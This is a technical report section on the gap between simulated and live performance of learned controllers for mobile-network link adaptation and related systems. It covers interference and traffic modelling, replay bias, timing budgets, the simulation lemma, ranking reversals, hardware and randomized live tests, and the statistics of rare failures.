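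They also found interference between cells on the same site, at 30% of 4G base stations and 61% of 5G ones. A simulator that counts only other sites as interferers leaves this out. They also report that when phones judge the channel by synchronization signals, as they commonly do, the measured SINR is lower than the SINR the data will get. Cells send these signals in fixed positions, so the signals collide persistently, whereas user data moves around the band and collides less.

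### A neighbour that switches on and off

Suppose a phone receives its wanted signal at 100 times the noise power, and a neighbouring cell's signal at 9 times the noise power when that cell transmits.

- neighbour off: SINR = 100 / 1 = 100, or 20 dB
- neighbour on: SINR = 100 / (9 + 1) = 10, or 10 dB

In Ding and colleagues' measurements, the MCS rose roughly linearly with SINR, by about three levels for every 4 dB. The neighbour therefore moves the best MCS by seven or eight levels, and it can do so from one slot to the next.

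If the neighbour now transmits at random in half of the slots, a simulator that replaces it with steady noise of the same average power has an interference of 4.5 and an SINR of 100 / 5.5, or 12.6 dB. To measure the effect of this simplification, we can assume that each scheme's rate is the theoretical limit of log₂(1 + SINR) bits per symbol, and that a block is lost if the SINR is below what its scheme requires.

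| Scheme chosen for | Bits per symbol if it succeeds | Slots that succeed | Average bits per symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dB, neighbour on | 3.46 | all | 3.46 |
| 12.6 dB, average interference | 4.26 | half | 2.13 |
| 20 dB, neighbour off | 6.66 | half | 3.33 |
| the true SINR of each slot | 3.46 or 6.66 | all | 5.06 |

The scheme that fits the average interference is the worst of the four because it fails whenever the neighbour transmits and wastes more than 7 dB when the neighbour is silent. Retransmissions would recover some of the lost blocks, but the controller has still learned a bad choice from a simulator whose average interference is exactly right.

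OLLA cannot follow such a neighbour either. With its default steps, it needs ten failures to come down by 10 dB and a hundred successes to climb back. Any scheme that needs between 10 and 20 dB fails in half of the slots, far above OLLA's target of 9.1%, so OLLA settles near the scheme for 10 dB. A controller that could predict when the neighbour will transmit would carry up to 46% more data. A trained controller could learn to do this, but if the simulated neighbour switches on and off to a regular timetable, the controller can learn the timetable and show a gain in simulation that will vanish on a live network with irregular traffic.

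Full-buffer training causes the opposite mistake. The controller has trained only on the 10 dB case, so it hasn't learned to use denser modulation at four in the morning, when the neighbour is almost always silent.

### When data arrive

The full-buffer assumption also prevents a simulator from calculating how long a packet waited, because an endless backlog has no arrival times. *System-Level Evaluation of LEO Satellite Communications Under Service-Driven Traffic Dynamics* (2026), a simulation study of low-orbit satellites, makes this point and uses random arrivals instead. It models some services as a Poisson process, in which packets arrive independently at a fixed average rate, and phone calls with a model that switches between talking and pausing states.

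Poisson traffic may still be much too smooth. In *Packet-Level Traffic Modeling … for Digital Twins*, Koktas and Rost (2025) fed a simulated Wi-Fi network about 950 MB of data from five devices in three ways, with the same average load each time. With Poisson arrivals, the network delivered 946 MB. With packet traces recorded from real applications, it delivered only about 310 MB, because long silences alternated with bursts that overflowed the buffers. With the paper's own traffic generator, which has an explicit idle state and allows for rare long gaps, it delivered about 500 MB, still some 60% more than with the recorded traces.

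These figures would not apply to a mobile network, because Wi-Fi devices compete for the channel while a base station schedules its users. The test does show that matching the average load is a poor check on a traffic model. An engineer should also compare the longest queues and the distribution of gaps between packets.

Irregular arrivals can also cause problems for controllers that count time in steps. *Towards Practical Operation of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Real-World Network Management* (Li, Madhukumar and colleagues, 2024) notes that simulators usually advance at fixed intervals, while requests on a real network may arrive back to back and then stop for a while. On a test network spread over three sites in Bristol, the researchers replayed the arrival times of real computing jobs to a controller that assigned processors. Adding a predictor of the next arrivals improved average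 latency by 35% compared with the same kind of controller without it.

### Interference that the report cannot contain

Modern base stations can send to several phones on the same blocks at once by aiming a separate beam at each. *When 5G MIMO Scaling Breaks* (2026) explains that a phone calculates its CQI from its own beam alone, before the base station picks the other phones. Their beams leak into the first phone's signal, so its actual SINR differs from the one it reported. The base station can estimate this leakage from long-term statistics of each phone's channel, and it can group phones whose beams overlap little.

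A simulator that calculates the channel quality indicator (CQI) after the grouping gives the controller information that no real base station has. Even without such grouping, the CQI is a poor measure of interference. *CQI-Based Interference Prediction for Link Adaptation in Industrial Sub-networks* (2025) attributes this to the compression of many blocks into one number, the coarse CQI scale and the delay before the report arrives.

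### Why a recorded trace can mislead

Instead of inventing traffic and interference, testers can record them on the live network and replay them to the new controller. This works if the controller's choices could not have changed what was recorded, but they often can change interference. In the example above, the scheme for 20 dB carries 6.66 bits per symbol and the scheme for 10 dB carries 3.46, so the same file takes about half as many radio resources with the denser scheme. Phones in the neighbouring cell then receive interference for about half as long, so their base station can also choose denser schemes and stop transmitting sooner. If the denser scheme fails and the base station has to resend, the effect is reversed. A trace recorded under OLLA therefore includes the neighbours' responses to OLLA, which may differ from their responses to the new controller.

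Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues (2022), in *CausalSim*, studied the problem in video streaming. A video player downloads a film in short chunks and picks the picture quality, and hence the size, of each one. Standard replay simulators take the download speed from the recording and update the seconds of video in store by

next buffer = max(0, buffer − chunk size / recorded speed) + chunk duration

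A connection takes time to reach full speed, so a cautious algorithm that requests small chunks records lower speeds than the network path could provide. Replay treats the recorded speed as a property of the path. Suppose the cautious algorithm recorded 2 Mb/s on a path that would carry a large chunk at 4 Mb/s, and a bolder algorithm with five seconds of video buffered requests a 12 Mb chunk. Replay predicts that the download will take six seconds and the video will freeze, but the real download would take three seconds, without a freeze.

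CausalSim separates the hidden condition of the path from the effect of the algorithm. It uses data from a trial that randomly assigned each viewer one of several algorithms, so the hidden conditions must have the same distribution in every group. One neural network estimates the hidden condition at each step, and another predicts from that estimate which algorithm was running. Training continues until these predictions are no better than chance, which means that the estimate no longer contains information about which algorithm was running. A third network then predicts what would have happened with a new algorithm under the same hidden conditions.

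The team tested this on more than 230,000 sessions from Puffer, a public streaming experiment, each time leaving out one algorithm and predicting its results from the others. On average, CausalSim's predicted distributions of stored video were 53% closer to the truth than those of the replay simulator and 61% closer than those of a neural network trained on the same logs without the correction. Its errors in predicting the share of time that the picture froze were 2–28%, compared with 49–68% for replay and 29–187% for the uncorrected network.

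The team then used CausalSim to retune an algorithm that froze often, and tested the new version live. The replay simulator had predicted that it would freeze 34% more than a rival algorithm, but with real viewers it froze about 30% less, so an operator who relied on replay would have discarded the better algorithm.

Replay sometimes worked. In about 30% of the comparisons, the uncorrected network was slightly better than CausalSim, and these were cases where the new algorithm acted much like the recorded one. It may therefore be safe to test a small change to OLLA's step sizes on old traces, but it is not safe to test a neural controller this way if its choices differ greatly from those of the recorded algorithm.

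Alomar and colleagues assume that the algorithm cannot affect hidden conditions such as the capacity of the path. This assumption mostly holds for video streaming, but in a mobile network the hidden conditions include transmissions from neighbouring cells, which change in response to the controller. To use the method, an engineer would have to treat a cluster of cells as one system and randomize by whole cluster or time period, because giving adjacent cells different rules would mix the rules' effects.

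### Later work on biased logs

Predictions based on radio logs can be wrong even if nobody replays the logs. Elhamirad, Thomas and Tajer (2026), in *From Confounding to Counterfactuals*, simulated a cell in which low load frees more resource blocks for each phone and also reduces interference. Phones with many blocks therefore had high data rates in the logs, but partly because interference was low. A straight-line fit to the logs predicted 49.2 Mb/s for a phone with all 100 blocks. When the simulator gave every phone all 100 blocks regardless of load, the average was 28.4 Mb/s, so the prediction was 73.3% too high. Including the cell's load in the fit cut the error to 9.8%.

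The size of the bias depends on the assumptions, which include an 18 dB loss in SINR between an empty and a full cell. Even with weaker interference, the logs would also hold hardly any examples of a full allocation in a busy cell, because the simulated scheduler gives a phone about 42 blocks at full load. No correction can make up for that missing data. A scheduler that learned from such logs, with the load among its inputs, delivered 19–42% less than the best possible allocation. Elhamirad and colleagues came within 0.5% of the best by also inferring each phone's hidden conditions, but on simulated data whose causes they had specified themselves.

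Other methods quantify their uncertainty or avoid changing the controller's behavior where data is scarce. *What If We Had Used a Different App?* (2024) estimates how a network would have performed under a different control program, with error bars that contain the true value with a probability the user sets. *Mowgli* (2024), a rate controller for video calls, learns improvements from production logs where they hold enough data and imitates the existing controller elsewhere. This is a sensible default for safety-critical use, though it limits how far the new controller can improve on the existing one.

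### Late reports and late feedback

Timing errors arise inside the equipment. In a simple simulator the controller observes the channel, acts and learns the result, all in one step. The 4G link that You and colleagues built has slots of 1 millisecond and works more slowly:

- The phone sends a CQI every 40 milliseconds, averaged over that period.
- The chosen MCS goes on air four slots after the base station starts to prepare the block.
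- The ACK or NACK arrives eight slots after that.

At the study's frequency of 2.68 GHz, the channel's coherence time at walking pace is about 31 milliseconds by the usual rule of thumb, so a single report averages over changes in the channel.

The base station runs several retransmission processes in parallel, each with its own block, so it makes about eleven further choices before the reply to a given one arrives. A training program that credits each ACK to the latest choice rewards the wrong action. You et al. avoid this by storing each state with the MCS from four slots later and the reply from twelve slots later. They also count retransmissions, because a block that gets through on the third attempt would otherwise look like a success, and the controller would learn to choose schemes that are too dense.

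### Decisions that arrive late

Computing also takes time, but a standard RL simulator stops its clock while the controller computes. The network in You et al. takes 0.5 milliseconds to choose an MCS, which is eight of the shortest 5G slots, and a training update takes more than 5 milliseconds, or more than eighty slots. The usual program for this kind of RL runs these steps one at a time, so a choice due during an update has to wait.

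The prototype runs a small decision module inside the base station's software and a training module outside it. The training module updates the main network every 50 slots and sends new weights to the decision module every 500. The decision module holds two copies of the network, so that one can keep making choices while the other loads the new weights. If no choice arrives within 0.5 milliseconds, the base station uses the previous modulation and coding scheme (MCS). About 90% of choices met this limit.

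Only some of the findings came from tests on hardware. Those tests used a pair of software-defined radios, whose signal processing runs on ordinary computers, in an indoor laboratory with a single user and a full buffer. The baselines were OLLA and BayesLA, which estimates each scheme's chance of success from past results.

| Test | Evidence | Result for the neural controller |
|---|---|---|
| Phone at rest | radio hardware | slightly more throughput than both baselines |
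| Phone carried on a walk | radio hardware | 40% more than BayesLA, 70% more than OLLA |
| Phone that walks, then stops | radio hardware | 15% more than BayesLA, 35% more than OLLA |
| ACKs delayed by 8 ms | replayed traces | loses 6.9% of its throughput; OLLA loses about 30% |
| Training every 10 to 100 ms | replayed traces | little difference up to 50 ms, clear drop at 100 ms |
| Late decisions | simplified simulation | the longer the delay, the lower the throughput |

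In the walking test, the neural controller had a block error rate of 14%, compared with 10% for OLLA and 23% for BayesLA. Replayed traces are more reliable here than in video streaming because they record the signal-to-noise ratio of a single link, which the choice of modulation and coding scheme does not change.

The 70% figure probably overstates the controller's advantage over a well-tuned OLLA. The researchers chose OLLA's step size in the test with the phone at rest, where the smallest value they tried, 0.001, worked best, and then kept it for the walking test. If that step is in decibels, like the offset it changes, OLLA would need more than 500 failed blocks to correct a drop of 5 dB, whereas the default steps need five. The prototype is good evidence that RL can run in real time on a 4G link. But because the controller learned on the radio link itself, the experiment did not show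 whether a controller trained in simulation would work on a real link.

### The time available in a commercial base station

A commercial base station leaves much less time than the laboratory did. *When AI has no time to think* (Soldati, Tatino and colleagues, 2026) gives the time budgets for equipment from Ericsson, one of the main manufacturers. Link adaptation gets roughly 10 to 30 microseconds in mid-band 5G and about 5 microseconds in high-band. The laboratory figure of 0.5 milliseconds, from You and colleagues, is 17 to 50 times the mid-band budget. The budget must also cover every scheduled user in every cell that the processing unit serves, as well as fetching the input data and moving it through memory. Timing only the neural network therefore underestimates the time needed.

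These limits exclude many designs. In Ericsson's benchmarks, networks with half a million to a million parameters took too long on both an ordinary processor and a graphics processor. Graphics processors gain speed by handling many requests in one batch, but link adaptation can't batch its decisions because each one affects the inputs of the next. The base station may reuse a choice over several slots until new feedback arrives, but this helps only a little because it still needs the new choice before the next transmission.

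Small networks fit the budgets. When trained directly, a network of about 3,500 parameters achieved 10–25% less throughput than one of about 115,000. When Soldati and colleagues instead trained a small network to imitate the large one, it performed nearly as well, even on test deployments that were new to it. The budgets come from one manufacturer's platform, and other equipment may allow more or less. A simulation result for a large network is not evidence of how it will perform on a live base station until someone has timed the whole path from input to action on the target hardware, under full load.

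### Differences in base-station software

A simulator with the right channel, traffic and timing may still handle packets by different rules from the real software. In *RAN Simulator Is NOT What You Need*, Le and Nikaein (2023) tested how much one such difference matters. At EURECOM, a French research institute, they trained controllers to share radio slots among factory vehicles that send video. Each vehicle needed 20 Mb/s and a round-trip delay of at most 50 milliseconds.

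The Twin5G system trains the controller on OpenAirInterface, a working open-source base station, with emulated traffic and radio channels. The "simulator" used for comparison is the same software with one change. The original sets the modulation and coding scheme according to the measured block error rate, while the simulator uses a rule based on the 3GPP standard. A controller trained on the simulator gave worse service when it ran on the original software.

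Twin5G's controller beat its rivals by 16% in service quality and by 19% in predictability, meaning how well service in training predicted service in the test. The rivals included the controller trained with the altered software and a standard RL controller trained without limits on its slots. Le and Nikaein attribute the first rival's poorer service to the MCS rule and the standard RL controller's unpredictability to the missing limits, so the 19% probably does not measure simulator error.

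They also tried a 10-millisecond control loop. Training went badly because real base-station software keeps running while the controller decides, so they had to cut the loop to under 2 milliseconds.

Le and Nikaein conclude that engineers should not use simulators of the radio network at all, but a three-page demonstration with one deliberate change is weak evidence for that. Their training and tests also used the same emulated traffic and channels, so the tests could not reveal errors in the propagation model. There is good support for the narrower lesson that engineers should run the real software inside the simulation where it is available, and otherwise feed identical inputs to the simulator and the real system and compare the MCS, the queue and the retransmissions slot by slot.

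### Symptoms in live data

The mismatches in this section appear differently in a network's logs, but many look alike in a weekly average. To tell them apart, an engineer needs per-slot records of the MCS requested, the MCS sent, the age of the CQI report, the resource blocks used and the activity of neighbouring cells.

| Mismatch | Symptom in live data |
|---|---|
| Simulated neighbours always transmit | BLER far below the simulated value and cautious MCS choices, mostly at quiet hours |
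| Interference modelled as steady noise | Average SINR agrees with the simulator, but failures cluster in slots when a neighbour transmits |
| Traffic spread evenly over the band | More failures on low-numbered resource blocks, even at light load |
| Traffic too smooth | Average load agrees, but the longest queues and delays are much worse |
| Other phones' beams missing from the CQI | At the same CQI, more failures when the base station serves several phones at once |
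| Replayed trace ignores the controller's influence | Neighbouring cells' interference changes when the controller goes live; predictions are worst where it departs most from the old rule |
| Channel reports too fresh in training | BLER rises with the age of the report and the speed of the phone |
| Feedback credited to the wrong choice | The MCS swings up and down over roughly the feedback delay; outcomes match choices better after a fixed shift in the log |
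| Decisions arrive late | The same MCS repeats while its inputs change, more often as more users become active |
| Base-station software follows another rule | The MCS sent differs from the one requested, or identical inputs give different results in the simulator, even on a steady channel |

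## Measuring the gap

The checks so far look at one part of the simulator at a time. An operator also has to find out how much all the errors together cost a particular controller. The usual measurements, from cheapest to most expensive, are these:

| Measurement | What it requires | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare simulated and recorded distributions | Ordinary logs | The order of events; responses to the controller's actions |
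| Predict live data held back from fitting | Logs that include the actions taken | Actions the old controller never took; small errors that build up |
| Sim-to-sim test | A second, different simulator | Anything that both simulators leave out |
| Hardware test | Real equipment in a laboratory | The variety of live sites, users and traffic |
| Randomized live comparison | A working service and months of data | Rare failures; differences smaller than chance variation |

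### Comparing the simulator with logs

The easiest measurement compares how often each value of SINR, delay or load occurs in the simulator and in the logs. A common measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest difference, across all thresholds, between the share of simulated values below a threshold and the share of recorded values below it. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

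A simulator can be seriously wrong even when the measured distance is zero. In the earlier example, a neighbouring cell lowers a phone's SINR from 20 dB to 10 dB whenever it transmits. Suppose the simulated cell switches on and off at random in every 1-millisecond slot, while the live cell transmits for ten seconds and then stops for ten. In both cases the SINR takes each value in half the slots, so the distributions match exactly. OLLA can track the live interference, because the ten failures or hundred successes it needs take a small fraction of ten seconds, but it cannot track the simulated interference. An engineer would catch this error by also comparing how long each spell of interference lasts.

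In a prediction test, the engineer gives the simulator a state and action from the log and compares the predicted next state with the recorded one, using data held back from the fitting. It is best to hold back whole days or whole sites, because adjacent time slots are nearly identical and randomly chosen ones would be almost the same as the data used for fitting.

The average error mostly reflects how accurate the predictions are for the actions the old controller usually took, because the log contains few examples of others. The engineer should therefore break the errors down by action and by condition. Even if these errors are small at each step, they can grow into a large gap, because each wrong prediction changes the state from which the next one starts.

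### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma bounds that growth. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced it in 2002 in work on exploration in reinforcement learning. It applies to one fixed controller running in two environments, here the live system and the simulator.

Suppose the live system and the simulator have the same rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The return is then at most 1 / (1 − γ) = 100. Let ε be the transition error, the sum of the absolute differences between the live and simulated probabilities of each next state. If a block can only succeed or fail, and it fails 10% of the time live but 9.5% in the simulator, the two differences are 0.005 each and ε is 0.01. The lemma requires the error to be at most ε in every state.

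V(s) is the expected return from state s in the live system, and V̂(s) is the expected return in simulation. P and P̂ are the live and simulated probabilities of the next state s′.

1. A return is the present reward plus the discounted return from the next state:
 V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′) V(s′)
 V̂(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P̂(s′) V̂(s′)
2. Subtract the second line from the first. The rewards cancel, and the rest splits into two parts:
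 V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ [P(s′) − P̂(s′)] V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)]
3. The first part comes from reaching the wrong next state. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so subtracting 50 from every V(s′) leaves this part unchanged. The values then lie between −50 and 50, and the part is at most 0.99 × 0.01 × 50 = 0.495.
4. The second part comes from everything that happens afterwards. Let D be the largest difference between V and V̂ in any state. An average of such differences cannot exceed D, so this part is at most 0.99 D.
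5. Together, D ≤ 0.495 + 0.99 D. Hence 0.01 D ≤ 0.495, and D ≤ 49.5.

In general,

D ≤ γε / (2(1 − γ)²)

An error of half a percentage point in the simulated failure rate therefore allows a gap of almost half the maximum return. If the rewards also differ by up to 0.01 per step, the allowed gap grows by only 0.01 / (1 − γ) = 1 point.

The bound is loose because step 5 charges the full 0.495 again at every step, as though the live and simulated histories could separate afresh each time. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead track how much probability the two histories still share. At least 99.5% of it survives each step, which leaves 61% after 100 steps. Their bound is

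D ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2))

or 100 − 66.9 = 33.1 with the same numbers. No better bound is possible from the same information, because a simple example reaches it. In the simulator, the system stays for ever in a state that pays 1 per step. On the live system it has a 0.5% chance per step of falling into a state that pays nothing and has no exit.

A cascading blackout somewhat resembles that example, but in link adaptation the base station resends a failed data block and the link carries on, so the gap should usually be far below the bound.

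The lemma is of little use for predicting a gap, but engineers can use it to see where accuracy matters. With γ = 0.9, the same transition error allows a gap of only 0.45 out of a possible 10. Lobel and Parr also give the original bound for an undiscounted task of H steps, εH(H − 1)/4. For a data block with at most five attempts, this is 0.05 out of 5, or 1%. Treating each block as a separate task, as Demirel and colleagues do, thus makes simulator errors look much less harmful, but it leaves out the effect of each choice on the queue and on neighbouring cells, where errors could last longer.

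The condition that ε holds in every state is the hardest to check. An average over a log cannot establish it, especially for states that only the new controller will reach. *Policy-aware* methods try to make the simulator accurate where the controller's results depend on it. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) justifies this approach with the tightness result, which implies that better analysis cannot shrink the bound much, so improvement has to come from how engineers train the simulator.

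If every controller's simulated performance is within D of its live performance, the controller chosen for performing best in simulation can fall short of the best live controller by up to 2D. The shortfall can reach 2D when the simulation understates the best live controller's performance by D and overstates the chosen controller's performance by D.

### When controllers change places

An operator who has to pick between two controllers needs the right order more than the right scores. For controllers A and B,

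live advantage of A = simulated advantage of A − [gap(A) − gap(B)]

If two controllers, A and B, both score 30 points lower on the live system than in simulation, their ranking stays the same. But if A leads by 5 points in simulation, then loses 12 on the live system while B loses only 3, B scores 4 points higher there.

He, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Hierarchical Coordinated Control with Continuation-Aware Policy Learning*, give figures for eight controllers on each of two tasks. In this sim-to-sim test, they trained in a fast, simple simulator and tested in a detailed one, with the same starting conditions and outside events in both.

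One task was to open and close eight entry ramps on an expressway in Changchun, China. Its fast simulator, a link transmission model (LTM), counts vehicles entering and leaving each stretch of road, while its detailed simulator, SUMO, models individual cars as they change lanes and merge. The other task was to run a virtual power plant, a group of solar panels, batteries, car chargers and air conditioning that an operator manages as one unit. Its fast simulator models the local grid as a single point, while its detailed simulator, OpenDSS, calculates voltages, losses and line limits along a distribution feeder.

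*End-to-end RL* sets the ramps or power levels directly. *Hierarchical RL* picks a mode for each ramp or device, and a conventional controller computes the exact settings. The untuned language model, Qwen3-8B, picks modes in the same way from a written description, without training on the task. The figures below are averages over five runs.

| Controller | Vehicles served, LTM | Vehicles served, SUMO | Power cost (yuan), fast simulator | Power cost (yuan), OpenDSS |
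|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 16,295 | 15,593 | 31,954 | 34,172 |
| End-to-end RL | 17,439 | 15,679 | 33,785 | 37,816 |
| Hierarchical RL | 17,044 | 16,132 | 30,685 | 33,515 |
| Untuned language model | 16,313 | 15,271 | 34,025 | 36,876 |
| Language model trained on the task | 17,286 | 16,625 | 30,942 | 32,679 |

End-to-end RL was 240 yuan cheaper than the untuned language model in the fast power simulator but 940 yuan more expensive in OpenDSS. The RL runs in the fast simulator had a standard deviation of 439 yuan, so RL's lead there may have been luck, which weakens the evidence for a reversal.

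On the expressway, end-to-end RL fell from first of the eight controllers in the LTM to fourth in SUMO. It still beat the untuned model, but its lead shrank from 1,126 vehicles to 408. Hierarchical RL, which had trailed it by 395 vehicles in the LTM, beat it by 453 in SUMO. Both of these margins are well above the variation between runs, so this is the clearer case of simulator results leading to the wrong choice of controller.

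The power results also suggest a cause, which is that training did not discourage power flows beyond the feeder's limits because the single-point simulator has no such limits. In OpenDSS, end-to-end RL requested flows that broke the limits in about 27 of the 144 steps in each 12-hour test, compared with 18 for the untuned model. The feeder model reduced those flows, so the undelivered energy had to be made up later or car batteries were left short of charge.

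The road operator would have had earlier warning from measurements other than the number of vehicles served. End-to-end RL served slightly more vehicles in SUMO than the conventional rule, but its average ramp queue was 52% longer, and queues spilled back onto city streets more than twice as often. On average, the longest closure of any ramp lasted 43 minutes under RL, compared with 25 under the conventional rule.

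A controller with a small gap can still perform poorly, so the gap alone is not a good basis for choosing one. Of the eight controllers, the conventional ramp rule had the second-smallest gap, at 4.3%, but also the second-lowest throughput in SUMO.

SUMO and OpenDSS are themselves simulators, so the test can't reveal errors they share with the simpler simulators. He and colleagues also adjusted the LTM's capacity and inflow to match SUMO, and converted the ramp thresholds from one simulator's scale to the other's. They point out that, because of this fitting, their traffic result shows less than transfer to an unfamiliar system would. On a real expressway, someone would have to do the same fitting with road measurements.

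### A hardware test for under $400

Hardware tests include real delays, noise and software. Lu and colleagues list shared platforms for radio tests, such as Colosseum and OpenRAN Gym. If a platform emulates the channel between its radios, the test covers the equipment but keeps any errors in the channel model.

*Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues, 2026) describes a much cheaper test bench for research on controllers of networked devices. The task is the video game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. One computer runs the game at 60 frames per second, and a camera films its screen. A second computer runs the controller and sends its moves through a small circuit board that acts as a keyboard. The board holds each key down for 116 milliseconds, the average for human typists. The score comes back over a cable. The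 parts cost less than $400, not counting the computers.

The team also built an intermediate version that has the camera but not the keyboard. In this version, the game waits for each move, as it does in simulation. They used the same standard RL algorithm to train one controller in each of the three set-ups for 10 million steps, then tested each controller over 100 games. On their scale, random play scores 0 and an average human player scores 1.

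| Trained in | Tested in | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Simulation | 11.6 |
| Simulation | Camera only | 0.006 |
| Simulation | Full hardware | 0.02 |
| Camera only | Camera only | 0.65 |
| Full hardware | Full hardware | 0.49 |
| Full hardware | Full hardware, picture shifted by 5 pixels | 0.02 |

The simulation-trained controller fell from 1,061% above human level to 99% below it when it had to use the camera. The camera image was slightly blurred, darker and distorted, which would hardly trouble a person. In this report's terms, an observation gap alone was enough to make the controller fail.

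After that collapse, the score could fall no further, so the test could not measure how much the keyboard and the running clock would have lowered it. The controllers trained on hardware give a rough idea, scoring 0.65 when the game waited and 0.49 when it didn't. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the difference may be chance.

Training on the hardware did not make the controllers robust. Moving the cropped picture up by five pixels reduced both hardware-trained controllers to nearly random play. A radio controller that works in one laboratory may likewise depend on details of that laboratory, and repeating the test in the same room would not reveal this dependence.

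Zhou and colleagues did not try to reduce the gap, for example by varying the images during training, so their figures are for direct transfer alone. Breakout scores also don't measure the size of the gap in a mobile network. Network engineers can still use the procedure of replacing one simulated component at a time and fixing the first replacement that makes performance collapse before adding another, but it is slow. The same 10 million training steps took 0.3 days in simulation, 8.2 days with the camera and 19.1 days on the full hardware.

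### Puffer and the randomized live comparison

A randomized live comparison assigns each user to a controller at random. The groups then differ only by chance and by controller, and analysts can estimate statistically how much of the difference in their results could be due to chance.

*Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2020) reports such a trial on Puffer, the streaming service whose data were later used to test CausalSim. The free Stanford University website carried six live television channels. Each session received one of several algorithms for choosing picture quality, and viewers did not know which. In about a year, Puffer streamed 38.6 years of video to 63,508 people. The main comparison covered five algorithms over eight months of 2019, with 637,189 streams and 13.1 years of video.

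One of the five, Pensieve, was a neural network trained by RL in a simulator. Its developers had reported that it beat simpler methods, including BBA, which sets the quality mainly by how many seconds of video are buffered. On Puffer, which ran over the real internet, Pensieve had no clear advantage over BBA. The picture froze for 0.17% of viewing time with Pensieve and 0.19% with BBA, a difference well within chance, and Pensieve's picture quality was lower.

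Part of this result may come from a reward gap. Pensieve was designed to maximise the amount of data per second of video, while BBA and the others used the trial's measure of picture quality. But a fairer comparison, between two versions of Yan and colleagues' own algorithm, Fugu, shows that training conditions mattered too. Fugu uses a neural network to predict how long each chunk of video will take to arrive, and a conventional planner to choose the quality. The version trained on Puffer's own data had the best picture of the five algorithms and froze for only 0.13% of the time. A version trained in an emulator, which replayed speeds recorded on other American broadband lines, did far worse with live viewers than any of the other algorithms.

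The recorded speeds were distributed very differently from those on Puffer, so the easiest measurement in the table above would have revealed the mismatch. The team corrected the distribution by retraining Pensieve on speeds recorded on Puffer. In another month-long trial, Pensieve improved but remained significantly worse than BBA. Replayed speeds still omit the effect of chunk size on speed, among other things.

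The trial also shows that a fair comparison can require years of live video. Even with at least 2.5 years of video per algorithm, the 95% confidence intervals for the share of time frozen ranged from ±13% to ±21% of the measured share. Yan and colleagues calculated that it takes about two years of video to reliably distinguish two algorithms whose true performance differs by 15%. Earlier papers had claimed improvements of 3% to 25% based on recorded speeds or on live tests lasting hours or days.

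Freezes affected only 4% of streams, about 4,900 per algorithm, and varied greatly in length. If they had all been alike, that many streams would have given an uncertainty of roughly ±3%. A few very long freezes and very long viewing sessions account for much of the remaining uncertainty. Slow connections accounted for 14% of viewing time but 83% of the time frozen, so a trial that concentrates on users with slow connections can yield more information from the same amount of video.

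A simulator can run every algorithm under identical conditions, so chance differences in conditions don't affect the comparison. But more runs won't correct a bias in the simulator.

A radio trial would be harder to run than Puffer, because the operator would have to randomize whole clusters of cells or periods of time instead of individual users. A region with thousands of phones might then supply only a few dozen independent units. The result might also go out of date sooner. On Puffer, versions of Fugu up to 11 months old did as well as one retrained every day, but a radio network that gains new sites and phones may change faster.

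### How many trials a rare failure needs

Some wireless links have a reliability target of one failure in 100,000 packets. Even a test that records no failures may not show that a link meets this target.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate with 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to exp(−np), and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −3.0. Hence

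p ≈ 3/n

A thousand trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. Showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 474,000. Measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 to within 20% takes about 100 failures, and so about 10 million trials.

These numbers hold only if blocks fail independently, and successive radio blocks do not. At one block per millisecond, 300,000 blocks take five minutes. A pedestrian's channel at 3.5 GHz stays roughly the same for 24 milliseconds, so those blocks sample only about 12,500 separate fades. If blocks within a fade succeed or fail together, the test shows only that the failure rate is below 3/12,500, or 1 in about 4,200. Sampling 300,000 fades takes two hours.

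Shadowing changes even more slowly. If the correlation distance is 13 metres, a pedestrian needs about nine seconds to reach a spot with fairly independent shadowing, and would have to walk for a month to visit 300,000 such spots. Testing the factory target of one failure in a billion would take 35 days of continuous transmission even if the blocks were independent, and more than two years if blocks shared fades.

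Testing can demonstrate ordinary reliability directly, but the strictest targets also require a statistical model of rare failures or a back-up that works when the link fails. Engineers can save time by testing at the cell edge or in heavy traffic, but to calculate an overall failure rate from the results, they must know how often those conditions occur on the live network.

### Guarantees from paired runs

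Simulation can reduce the number of live trials if engineers pair each live run with a simulated run of the same controller under the same conditions. They record the difference between the two runs, and two standard statistical methods derive guarantees from these pairs.

The first method bounds the gap in individual runs. Suppose an engineer draws 59 sets of conditions at random and the largest gap among them is 8 points. If more than 5% of all conditions had a larger gap, the chance that all 59 draws missed them would be below 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. The engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the gap is at most 8 points in at least 95% of conditions. For a new set of conditions, the simulated score minus 8 is a reasonable lower limit for the live score. This method requires no assumptions about the shape of the gap's distribution or how the simulator works.

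The second method estimates average live performance:

live average ≈ average of many simulated runs + average of (live − simulated) over the pairs

Pairing each live run with a simulated one corrects any constant bias in the simulator. The paired estimate is precise if the simulated and live scores rise and fall together. If the scores have correlation ρ and equal variance across runs, then with plenty of simulated runs, the variance of the estimate is 2(1 − ρ) times that of an average over the live runs alone. At ρ = 0.9 the factor is 0.2, so 20 pairs give the same precision as 100 unpaired live runs. Below ρ = 0.5, this simple version is less precise than the live average alone. A simulator that is always 10 points too optimistic can therefore be more useful here than one that is right on average but whose error varies from run to run.

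Both methods rest on the same assumptions:

- The pairs are independent, and the engineer draws them at random from the conditions that the controller will meet in service. Fifty-nine runs on one quiet street say little about the rest of the city.
- The engineer fixes the controller and the simulator before collecting the pairs. Anyone who tunes either of them on the pairs needs fresh ones for the guarantee.
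- The network does not change afterwards.

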